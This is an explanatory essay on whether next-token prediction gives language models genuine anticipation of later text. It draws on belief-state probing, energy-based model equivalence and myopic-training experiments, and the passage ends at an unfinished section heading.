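# Does next-token prediction give language models anticipation of the future, or only static pattern recognition?

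## From recognising still images to predicting text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it by next-token prediction, in which the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT grew out of these models. Because the model is trained to predict what comes next, some researchers think it has a forward-looking intelligence that earlier image-recognition programs lacked. Others think it only recognises patterns, as those programs did, but in text instead of images.

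The disagreement predates chatbots. In 2014 Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to neuroscience, complained in The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* that his field had been off course for fifty years. Vision researchers knew that eyes, heads and the world all move, he said, but they set movement aside to work on "spatial inference", the simpler problem of identifying what a single still picture contains. In his view they had ignored the most important part of vision, since a system must first learn to see things as they change over time. His alternative, hierarchical temporal memory, imitated the neocortex, the sheet of brain tissue that, in his theory, constantly predicts what the senses will detect.

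Three leading figures in machine learning commented on Hawkins's work in the same article, and none of them defended relying on static data. Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, thought Hawkins's focus on time was very important and conceded that "most of the current deep learning work assumes a static representation, unchanging over time". (Deep learning is the training of artificial neural networks with many layers.) He suspected that the emphasis would shift as applications moved from still images to video, and from picking names out of text to handling whole sentences about actions. Andrew Ng, formerly of Google, wrote that most deep learning researchers also cared about learning from sequences but had not yet found a satisfying way to do it. Geoffrey Hinton credited Hawkins with great insights into the computations a brain must perform, but objected to his method, calling his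 algorithms "disappointing" so far. In a talk the year before, Hinton had argued that researchers should keep what works and make it more like the brain only where that helps.

Norvig's guess has held up well for text, but Hawkins has not accepted language models as the remedy he was asking for. He counted ChatGPT among "more limited forms of AI" in Jiemian's *AI will not destroy humanity*, though his company Numenta makes technology for running such models cheaply. His colleague Viviane Clay objected in The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory* that a language model starts with language and finds statistical patterns in it, whereas a child learns words only after much experience of the things they stand for. The 2014 complaint was about both time and movement, and training on text addresses at most the time part.

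### How the two kinds of model learn

The image classifier that made deep learning famous dates from 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes a network with 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, that learned from 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. The network takes one picture and gives a probability to each label. A loss function measures how little probability the correct label received, and training adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. On new pictures, the network's first choice was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the correct label was missing from its top five 17.0% of the time.

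The order of the photographs makes no real difference in this procedure, because no picture bears on the next. Hawkins, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* episode, compared such networks to the old laboratory experiment of flashing an image at someone and asking what it is. Vision researchers had long argued against him that recognition cannot need movement, because people can name a picture that appears too briefly for their eyes to move. He answered on The Jim Rutt Show that many small regions of cortex pool their guesses about the flashed image, and that each of them originally learned its model of the object through movement. The claim about movement is harder to accept as it stands given the 2012 network, which learned to name objects from still images alone. But Hawkins could fairly reply that he meant knowing a cup's shape or what it will do when somebody tips it, which is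 more than being able to name it.

A language model learns from running text. Suppose that a training text contains the words "the river rose after the storm". The model receives "the river rose after the" and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave "storm" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39; at a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69. Averaged over a text of T tokens, this is the cross-entropy loss:

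L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the expression after the bar is all the tokens before it. The model makes its predictions for all positions of a text in one pass, and a mask inside the network stops each position from using later ones. The labels come from the text itself, so nobody has to write them by hand. The target is always the exact token, whereas Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather have systems predict an abstract representation of what comes next. To produce text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

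For a single position, this is the same loss that trained the image classifier. A sceptic can describe a language model as a classifier whose input is the text so far, rather than an image, and whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. That description is accurate for the training objective, but it doesn't cover what the network computes between input and output, which is what the two sides disagree about.

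Next-item prediction also predates 2014. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used it to represent time in neural networks. He reasoned that a network can reproduce its current input by copying it, but must be sensitive to order to predict the next one. His network received one item at a time, along with a copy of its internal activity from the previous step, which served as its memory. He rejected the common alternative of presenting a whole sequence at once in a buffer, because a buffer sets a rigid limit on length and a pattern shifted by a few places becomes a different pattern to the network.

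Most language models today are transformers, which lay out the tokens of a text side by side, up to a maximum length, and add information about each token's position. By Elman's standard, they again represent time as space. The causal mask restores direction only in the sense that information flows from earlier tokens to later ones.

One of Elman's experiments shows how a predictor's scores can mislead. He trained a small network to predict a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. The other bits were random. After 600 passes, the network's average error dropped at every third bit, where prediction was possible, and stayed high elsewhere. The individual outputs showed that the network was applying the same rule to the last two bits at every step. Because that rule was reliably correct only at every third bit, the error curve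 made it look as if the network had learned the timing.

### Looking inside: hidden states, probes and interventions

Researchers who want to know more than a model's scores examine its hidden states. In a transformer, these are the vectors, often thousands of numbers long, that each layer computes at each token position. Later layers at the same position build on these vectors, and later positions can use them too. If a model represents anything about text it has not yet written, that representation must be somewhere in these vectors.

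The practice of reading hidden states goes back to networks of Elman's type. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained one on strings from a finite-state grammar, a small set of states with permitted steps between them. When they grouped the network's hidden states by similarity, they found that these encoded information about the entire path through the grammar, to the extent that it mattered for prediction.

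A linear probe is the usual tool today. The researcher collects hidden states from many texts, records a property for each, such as which word appears five tokens later, and fits a linear formula that predicts the property from the hidden state. If the formula also works on texts not used in the fitting, the hidden states contain the information. They may contain it for a trivial reason, though. After "the river rose after the", a probe could guess that "flooded" is coming soon merely because storms and floods are often mentioned together. Researchers therefore need to compare the probe's accuracy with a baseline, which is how well the later word can be guessed from the visible words alone.

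Another of Elman's experiments gave a strong but ambiguous result. He put the consonants b, d and g in random order and followed each with fixed vowels, giving "ba", "dii" and "guuu". The network learned to predict the vowels well and the consonants badly. But Elman had coded each letter as six features, and the error on the feature that separates consonants from vowels stayed low throughout. The network could predict that a consonant was due, but not which one. To do this, its hidden state had to differ between the first "u" and the third.

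One could call the difference memory (one "u" has gone by) or anticipation (two are still to come). In this sequence the two descriptions contain the same information, so no probe could distinguish them. We can test whether a model anticipates when the past does not determine what comes later, especially when the model is writing a text that could end in several ways.

An intervention can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. For example, a model might be writing about a day trip that could end at a lake or in a forest, and a probe might detect "lake" ten words early. The researcher alters the hidden state so that the probe detects "forest" instead, then lets the model continue. If the trip now ends in the forest, the representation helped determine the later word, whereas if it still ends at the lake, the model did not use the information the probe found. A stronger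 result would be a change in the words leading up to the destination as well, such as walking boots in the bag instead of a towel. A large enough change to the hidden state can also disrupt a network in ways unrelated to its normal working, so researchers compare interventions with equally large changes in random directions.

### Pretraining and what comes after it

Training on the next token, or pretraining, is only the first stage. Deployed chatbots have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete answer and a procedure scores it, for example by estimating which answer people would prefer or by checking the solution to a mathematics problem. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring answers and lowers it for those in low-scoring ones. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, get much of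 their skill from this stage.

Reinforcement learning rewards early tokens according to how the whole answer turned out, which gives the model a direct incentive to prepare for what comes later. The model also learns from text it wrote itself. On The Jim Rutt Show, Clay criticised deep networks for assuming data that can be shuffled, whereas a creature moving through the world generates its own next experience. That criticism fits pretraining, where the model's predictions don't affect the next training text, but it fits reinforcement learning much less well.

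Reinforcement learning after pretraining makes it harder to tell what next-token prediction contributes. If a deployed chatbot plans the end of a sentence, the planning may come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. Experiments on models that have only been pretrained therefore give clearer evidence.

### Three meanings of "predicting the future"

Much of the argument conflates abilities that a model could have separately. One is anticipating later text, which means representing some feature of the text beyond the next token in a way that affects what the model writes now. The future here is the rest of the document, which already exists during training but is hidden from the model.

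Another kind of anticipation is forecasting events, or giving probabilities to things that have not yet happened. A model could be excellent at predicting how paragraphs end and poor at predicting elections. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, similarly objects that language models predict what a person would say and not what will happen. Conversely, a program that looks up how often incumbents win can make respectable election forecasts without representing any later words.

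The last is using predictions to choose actions, which is closest to what Hawkins wanted. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024), in *The Thousand Brains Project*, outline a system that learns from sequences of sensation and movement that it generates itself, and outputs motor commands. They distinguish model-free policies, which produce a practised response quickly, from model-based policies, which use a learned model of objects to choose actions in an unfamiliar setting. The distinction is useful regardless of the merits of their system, much of which is still a plan. According to *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025), some of the theory's ideas, particularly about how a system learns objects composed of other objects, have not yet been tested in computational models.

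Hawkins told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a person's model of a coffee cup has hardly any time in it, while their model of a phone includes expectations about what will happen after they switch it on. Static pattern recognition here means a learned mapping from input to output in which no representation of what comes later affects the output. It can be very accurate, and on familiar material it may behave just like anticipation. The table therefore gives, for each meaning, a case where the two should behave differently.

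| What the system predicts | A static pattern recogniser | An anticipating system | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later text | Picks each token to suit the words so far; a later word plays no part until its turn comes | Represents a later word early and writes towards it | Changing the early representation changes the later word, or the words leading up to it, as the hypothesis predicts |
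| Events in the world | Gives the answer that past texts gave in similar cases | Adjusts for what is different this time | Forecasts beat simple base rates on questions whose answers nobody knew when the model made them |
| Results of its own actions | Repeats the action that usually went with such a situation | Compares the likely results of several actions | When one action's result changes, the choice changes without new training or practice |

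## What next-token prediction requires in theory

By the chain rule, a basic identity of probability theory, the correct probability of the next token depends on everything that could follow it. A language model's training objective therefore reaches further ahead than the next token, even though the model's output concerns only that token.

### From single tokens to whole continuations

By definition, the probability of B given A is p(A, B) / p(A), so p(A, B) = p(A) · p(B | A). Applying this again and again to a continuation y₁, …, y_T of a context x gives:

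p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Every factor on the right is a next-token probability. If all of them are correct, their product is the correct probability of the whole continuation. Conversely, we can calculate next-token probabilities from the probabilities of all whole continuations. We add up the probabilities of the continuations that share a beginning to get the probability of that beginning. Dividing this by the probability of the beginning that is one token shorter gives the probability of the last token, given the tokens before it.

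Suppose people continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 30% of the time and "an auditor" 10% of the time. For simplicity, each word counts as one token. The correct probability of "an" is then 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. After "an", the probability of "accountant" is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the original 0.6.

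Training pushes a model towards that 0.7. If it gave "an" and "a" a probability of 0.5 each, its average loss would be 0.693. With 0.7 and 0.3, the average loss is 0.611, the lowest possible. The 0.7 is already a sum over the words that could follow "an". If writers replaced "auditor" with "bookkeeper", the correct probability of "an" would fall to 0.6, even though the words before the article had not changed.

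A model could assign the right probability to "an" without representing "accountant" or any other noun that might follow. A program could get 0.7 by counting how often "an" follows this opening in the training text. The writers of that text had their nouns in mind, so the counts already reflect the sum over nouns. That program would predict correctly using only static pattern recognition. Counting fails for openings that never occurred in training, which include almost any text longer than a few words. For those, a model needs something that carries over from similar cases. That could be a guess at the coming noun, which researchers have looked for in the Qwen-3 language models using the same choice between "a" and "an". It could also be a cruder association between a topic and an article.

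The argument also assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly correct. If a model overestimates the probability of each token in a 100-token continuation by 1%, it overestimates the probability of the whole continuation by a factor of about 2.7.

### Models that score whole responses

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, extended the chain-rule argument by comparing language models with energy-based models. An energy-based model gives one score to a complete response. The probability of a response is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all possible responses. Such a model looks ahead by construction, since it scores only complete responses. Blondel and colleagues proved that the two kinds of model correspond one to one: for every way of scoring whole responses, exactly one set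 of next-token scores gives every response the same probability. They convert one into the other with a recursion:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

Here s is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next token, and q(s, y) is the score that the next-token model uses for y. The part of the whole-response score that comes from adding y to s is r(s, y). If the score doesn't divide naturally into parts, all of it can go to the last token. V(s) measures what lies ahead and equals log Σⱼ exp q(s, j), where j runs over all possible next tokens. The probability of y is exp(q(s, y) − V(s)). Nothing follows the last token of a response, so there q equals r. Because V at one step depends on q at the following step, the calculation runs backwards from the ends of the responses.

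To apply this to the example, let the whole-response scores be log 6 for "an accountant", log 1 for "an auditor" and log 3 for "a bookkeeper". Their exponentials are 6, 1 and 3, in the same proportions as before. The entire score goes to the nouns, so r is zero for both articles.

| Text so far | Scores q of the possible next tokens | V |
|---|---|---|
| "… is an" | "accountant": log 6; "auditor": log 1 | log (6 + 1) = log 7 |
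| "… is a" | "bookkeeper": log 3 | log 3 |
| "… is" | "an": 0 + log 7; "a": 0 + log 3 | log (7 + 3) = log 10 |

The probability of "an" is exp(log 7 − log 10), which is again 0.7. The article has no score of its own, so its probability comes entirely from the nouns it can lead to. In reinforcement learning, V is called the soft value function, and the recursion is a version of the Bellman equation, the standard rule for calculating a decision's value from the situations it leads to.

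That connection matters for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Developers typically reward the model for good answers and penalise it for moving too far from its pretrained version. With a suitable weighting of the penalty, the ideal outcome multiplies each answer's pretrained probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales. Suppose the reward is log 3 for "a bookkeeper" and zero for the other two endings. The three weights become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9, so rewarding the noun raises the probability of the article "a" before it from 0.3 to 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56.

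Blondel and colleagues also showed that the two kinds of model have the same lowest possible loss when they learn from examples. They trained very small transformers of both kinds, with so few tokens and such short responses that they could compute every sum exactly. Both kinds reached the same minimum, and their losses stayed close throughout training. Some researchers blame failures of planning on teacher forcing, the standard practice of training each prediction on the true earlier tokens. Blondel and colleagues argue that the best solution under teacher forcing already looks ahead, so the failures must come from the difficulty of reaching that solution.

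A lay summary on the conference page for *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* goes further, describing a perfect next-word predictor as "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The "as if" matters because a program can produce the same text without planning ahead. Suppose one program first draws "accountant", "auditor" or "bookkeeper" with the right probabilities and then writes the article to match. Another first draws the article, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and then picks a noun to fit. Only the first program chooses the noun before it starts writing, but their texts have exactly the same statistics, so no amount of output could show which program wrote it.

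### Ideal functions and finite networks

The correspondence holds between functions, which we can picture as enormous tables with an entry for every possible context and next token. Converting next-token scores into whole-response scores takes little computation, because each step only subtracts a V that can be computed from the model's own scores. The other direction requires a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of just 20 tokens, so no network computes its probabilities with that sum. It has to learn a shortcut that approximates V during training.

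Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that q has a "dual task": it must include both a token's immediate score and the value of all its possible futures, using a network that sees only the past. Their theorem about equal minima leaves out error from imperfect training and from a network that is too small.

They do give a bound for imperfect networks. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token model and the ideal one is at most 2T times the largest error in any score q, where T is the maximum length of a response. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The bound quickly becomes loose. For responses of 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, it is 10, which would allow the two models' probabilities for a whole response to differ by a typical factor of about 22,000. They also cite a theorem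 that some transformer can make the error as small as one likes, but its vectors may have to grow with the vocabulary, and the theorem doesn't show that training would find such a network.

A transformer is also constrained because it applies the same number of layers to every token, whether the token completes a stock phrase or opens a mathematical proof. For the proof, the correct V may depend on consequences that no fixed number of layers can work out. Writing intermediate steps gives a model more computation before it answers, but Blondel and colleagues leave the effect of such steps on their result for future work.

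The mathematics shows that a next-token objective can reward looking ahead, contrary to one sceptical argument. It doesn't establish how much of the ideal lookahead a trained network has.

### What a predictor has to keep track of

Another line of theory, computational mechanics, is mainly about what information an ideal predictor must retain from the text so far. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use the example of a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. This source is a simple hidden Markov model, which moves between internal states that an observer cannot see and emits a symbol with each move. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can only work out how likely each state is.

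Suppose one observer has just seen "01" and another has seen "10":

| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 is due | Fixed 1 is due | Random bit is due | Next symbol is 0 | Symbol after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The three probabilities in the middle of each row are the observer's belief state. An observer who has seen "01" knows it was the fixed pair, so the random bit is next. For an observer who has seen "10", the random bit is equally likely to have been the 1 or the 0. Both observers should give 0 and 1 equal odds of coming next, but they should expect different symbols after that.

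The observer uses Bayes' rule to update the belief state after each new symbol. For each state the source could now be in, the observer adds up the probabilities that the source reached it while emitting the symbol that appeared, then rescales the totals to sum to one. If a 1 comes next in both cases, the first observer knows that the fixed 0 is due, and the second knows that the random bit is due. A predictor that had ignored the difference between "01" and "10" because the immediate odds were the same would now give the wrong odds. Training on the next token can therefore reward keeping a distinction that doesn't affect the next token but will affect a later one.

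A recurrent network like Elman's must meet this requirement because it carries forward only its internal activity and can't recover anything it drops. A transformer, however, can look back at every earlier token in its window. It could give even odds after both "01" and "10" without recording any difference between them, then compute the answer from scratch using all three tokens at the next position. Shai and colleagues therefore call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

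*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the past to which the complete past would add nothing for predicting any feature of the future. The complete past itself meets this definition, and a transformer can always access it, up to the length of its window, so a belief state is informative only if it is compact. To help compact summaries form, the paper proposes an extra training objective in which the transformer also predicts its own next hidden state. There would be less need for this objective if ordinary next-token training reliably produced such summaries.

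### Belief states in small transformers

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues trained transformers with four layers, hidden states of 64 numbers and a window of ten tokens. The training data came from hidden Markov models, so they could calculate the correct belief state for every possible input. They fitted a linear probe from the transformers' hidden states to those belief states.

Their first source, Mess3, has three states and three symbols, and each state tends to persist and to favour one symbol. Its belief states form an intricate fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The probe recovered that fractal from the last layer with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they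 shuffled which belief state went with which input, the probe placed every point in the middle of the triangle.

The picture gives little evidence that the network represents the more distant future. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that Mess3's belief states and next-symbol probabilities are linear transformations of each other. A network that represented only the next-symbol probabilities would therefore pass the same test.

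The other source avoids this problem. It produces the same kind of bit stream as Elman's, with two random bits followed by one that depends on them, and it has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Shai and colleagues' probe could not recover these belief states well from any single layer, but it could from the hidden states of all layers together. They then measured the distance between every pair of belief states as the network represented them. These distances matched the distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, where R² is the share of variation that one quantity accounts for in another, but matched the distances between next-bit probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. So the network held information about later bits beyond what it needed to predict the next one. The belief states include how sure an observer can be about the timing of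 the cycle, which Elman's network had not learned. But the transformer had much more training, so we can conclude little from the comparison about which type of network is better.

A belief state is still a summary of the past, like the network activity that separated the first "u" in Elman's "guuu" from the third. It determines the odds of everything that may follow without picking out any particular later symbol. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network used what the probe found. Training tends to produce the neat linear layout, but good prediction does not require it. They mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the same bit stream perfectly without that layout.

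Bayesian updating is step by step, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 to see how they get around this. The attention mechanism, which lets one position draw on earlier ones, approximated the belief state by a sum:

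belief ≈ long-run average + one correction for each token so far

Each token's correction is the change it would justify if the observer had seen no other token. Corrections fade with distance. In one version of Mess3, each step back multiplied them by about 0.55, so a token five places back had about 5% of its original influence. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, then adjusted the rough sum of these corrections to something close to the true belief state.

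In some versions of Mess3, a token's influence should alternate between positive and negative with each further step. A single attention head (one unit of the attention mechanism) cannot produce that pattern because its attention weights are never negative, and networks with one head predicted worse. Adding a second head solved the problem.

These networks also used the transformer's loophole. At each position, they computed the belief state directly from the earlier tokens, not from the belief state at the previous position, because a one-layer transformer has no other way to do it. The networks did represent the belief state, but they did not need to store it for later use.

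### From artificial sources towards natural text

Natural text depends on far more than three or five unseen states, including the topic, the writer's opinion and the grammar of the current clause. If each combination needed its own entry in the belief state, no network would be large enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained a transformer on five small sources arranged in a chain and found that it kept a separate belief state for each, in directions of the hidden state almost perpendicular to one another. This takes much less space than a joint belief state, because the total size is the sum of the separate sizes rather than their product.

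*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) found the same for sources that react to each other. In one experiment, up to five simulated agents passed symbols around a circle, as in the game of telephone. For five agents, a joint belief state would need 59,048 dimensions, while separate belief states would need 40 in total. The network's hidden states used about as many dimensions as the separate belief states.

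Ehrlich and colleagues also ran the intervention missing in 2024. With two interacting agents, they replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence, then checked the next prediction. The prediction moved about 98% of the way from where an ineffective edit would have left it to the ideal prediction for the new belief. This is good evidence that the network used the representation, at least for that pair of agents. This kind of control worked less well for some other sources, and all the networks were small and trained on artificial data.

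Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary writing. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, he nudged its hidden states at each token in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then changed to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring of all eight. A new model with 110 million parameters then learned to predict this text without any information about the nudges.

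A probe on the new model's best layer recovered the ideal belief state with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. But a control model reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, even though its training text jumped between the eight directions at random and so contained no ring. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising the direction in the current words. Only the remaining 0.08 or so can reflect information about how the hidden variable moves, which would help predict its next move. A modest result is not surprising because the planted signal was faint, but the fit is much weaker than the near-perfect fits from artificial sources.

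Balcells and colleagues instead tested ready-made language models on artificial text. They gave six open models, from Google, Meta and the Qwen team, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The language models received no further training, so they had to learn each source from the prompt alone. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. Where belief states contained information beyond the next-letter probabilities, the hidden states did too. Replacing the relevant part of the hidden state with a suitable belief left the predictions about as good as before, whereas an unrelated belief made them much worse.

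This is the best evidence so far that the theory applies to full-sized language models, but Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often belief states form. The predictions were also less impressive than the probes. For a typical source, Qwen3.5-9B, the model they studied most closely, predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters and needs no belief state. The hidden states often contained better predictions than the model's final output, so some of the information is apparently lost before the output.

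Unmodified natural text has no known belief states to compare with a model's hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the hidden states of Google's Gemma-2-9B for triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, in which each corner would stand for one state. It found 13 candidates. Because such shapes can arise by accident, it also tested whether a point's position within the shape helped with prediction more than any single feature did. Three candidates passed clearly for points near the corners, and four for points in the interior. The paper calls this preliminary evidence and leaves open whether models trained on natural text develop such representations.

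## Whether training on the next token prepares a model for later ones

A language model's hidden states can contain information that becomes useful several tokens later, but this alone doesn't show that training prepared the model for those tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes information that is useless at the current position but helps at later ones. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the current token, and that information happens to help later too.

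If models pre-cache, next-token training leads them to compute information that helps predict later text, even when this makes their prediction of the next word worse. The alternative explanation, called breadcrumbs, is that models only appear to prepare for later text. Neighbouring words depend on many of the same things, so information computed to predict the next word also helps predict later ones.

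### How a later error changes an earlier computation

Pre-caching is possible even though the loss at each position measures only how well the model predicted the next token. To predict the token after position j, a transformer reads hidden states that it computed at earlier positions. A bad prediction at j may therefore be partly due to the computation at some earlier position i, and training corrects the computation at both positions.

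Suppose, to keep the positions apart, that each position i has its own copy θᵢ of the network's parameters. Let ℓⱼ be the average loss at position j. The gradient, from which training calculates how to change the parameters, is then a sum over pairs of positions:

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

A term with j = i changes the computation at a position to improve the prediction at that position, while a term with j > i changes it to improve a later prediction. Only terms with j > i can teach a model to pre-cache.

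Wu and colleagues delete the terms with j > i and call the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states and learn how to read them, but during training a mistake at one position no longer affects what the network learns to compute at earlier ones. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching contributes. They also prove that this procedure produces a truly myopic model, but the proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a single bowl), which is not true of neural networks, so the case rests mainly on the experiments.

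### A task that rewards preparation

To find out whether ordinary training can produce pre-caching at all, Wu and colleagues invented a task that is very hard without it. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct answer is simply xₙ. If it is on, the correct answer depends on the ten previous numbers:

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

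Computing sin(10xₙ) at position n never helps with the answer at n, but it can help with later answers. If a two-layer transformer computes the sine at each position in its first layer, its second layer can later collect ten of these sines and add them up. Otherwise, the second layer would have to compute all ten at once from the raw numbers.

Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers both ways on 30 million sequences. The table gives their losses, divided by p to make the columns comparable:

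| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models hardly learned the task. At p = 1, they did only as well as a program that always answers zero. The ordinary models learned it even at p = 0.01, where the switch stays off for the next ten positions about 90% of the time and most of the sines are never needed.

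Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary models relied on pre-caching. After the first layer, the hidden state at each position contained sin(10x) for that position's number x, but not for earlier numbers. The probes could not have calculated the sines themselves, because x and sin(10x) have practically no linear relationship.

This is convincing evidence that a loss on immediate answers can train a network to prepare for later ones. The preparation is limited to doing some computation early in case a later answer requires it. The model can't predict whether the switch will come on, and its hidden state doesn't represent what comes next.

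Wu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with extra zeros. Predicting another zero in the padding takes almost no computation, so the network can start working out the product at these positions. The ordinary model became more accurate with longer padding. The myopic model became less accurate, falling from 39% to 5% on pairs of five-digit numbers. Its training did not reward using the padding to prepare for later tokens, and the longer input probably made the relevant digits harder to find.

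### Small gaps in ordinary text

A model trained on natural text does not have to pre-cache in this way. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. They also trained a version that could not read earlier hidden states, so it predicted each token from only the one before it.

| Model | Cross-entropy loss |
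|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means the ordinary model typically gave the correct token about 13% more probability than the myopic one did. That difference is noticeable but small compared with the benefit of access to earlier hidden states, which lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model achieved 94% of that reduction with breadcrumbs alone. In a test on longer text from books, the myopic model was better at the start of a sequence, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but it fell behind as the earlier text grew longer.

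The gap could be small even if the ordinary model pre-caches a lot, because the model might lose much accuracy on the next token and gain only slightly more on later ones. Wu and colleagues checked this with another model, which took its hidden states for earlier tokens from the finished ordinary model. Those states already included any preparation for later tokens, so the new model could be trained solely to predict the next one. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. At this model size, then, ordinary training gives up very little accuracy on the next token to improve later predictions.

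Larger models seem to pre-cache more. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap grew with model size, and they judged that pre-caching was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. In the 410-million-parameter model, however, the part of the gradient that serves the current position stayed larger throughout training than the part that serves later positions.

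The Pythia result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one. The larger models needed more text than the experiment provided, so all the Pythia runs started from models already trained in the ordinary way. The measured gap could be too small if the myopic versions kept some of the pre-caching they began with, or too large if myopic training disrupted a network that had learned to rely on pre-caching. Both experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, so neither could detect preparation for the next paragraph.

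Myopic training can also produce anticipation. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", representing "accountant" early helps a model predict "an" rather than "a" as the next token. Myopic training would reward that representation just as ordinary training does, so it would count as a breadcrumb by the definitions above, even though the model is anticipating a later word. The small gap in GPT-2 therefore shows that models of that size rarely compute something solely for later use. It leaves open how often they represent a later word because doing so helps predict the next token.

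### Errors that accumulate

A well-known objection to next-token prediction is that errors accumulate as a model writes. If the model has a 1% chance of error at every token, its chance of writing T tokens without an error is 0.99ᵀ. For 200 tokens this is about 13%, so more than 86% of answers of that length contain a mistake. Critics often associate the argument with Yann LeCun. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) cite a lecture he gave that year, but also trace versions of the argument to research from 2006 and 2010 on imitation learning and related problems.

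The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that there is only one right answer and that the model can never recover from a mistake. Those assumptions are reasonable for copying out a long number, but not for writing a letter, where thousands of wordings would do and an awkward sentence doesn't spoil the next one. Even when only one answer is right, a program can check the model's output, go back to where the model went wrong and have it try again.

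Bachmann and Nagarajan object that the argument is too favorable to next-token prediction. It assumes that the model has learned to predict each token with 99% accuracy when the preceding tokens are correct. Such a model has learned the plan and makes errors only in carrying it out. They ask whether training always achieves this accuracy.

They suspect the problem is teacher forcing, in which the model sees the true earlier tokens during training, even where it would have written something else. This gives the model part of the answer. If the whole answer requires planning, seeing the true beginning may make the rest easy enough to finish without a plan.

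### A shortcut through a star-shaped graph

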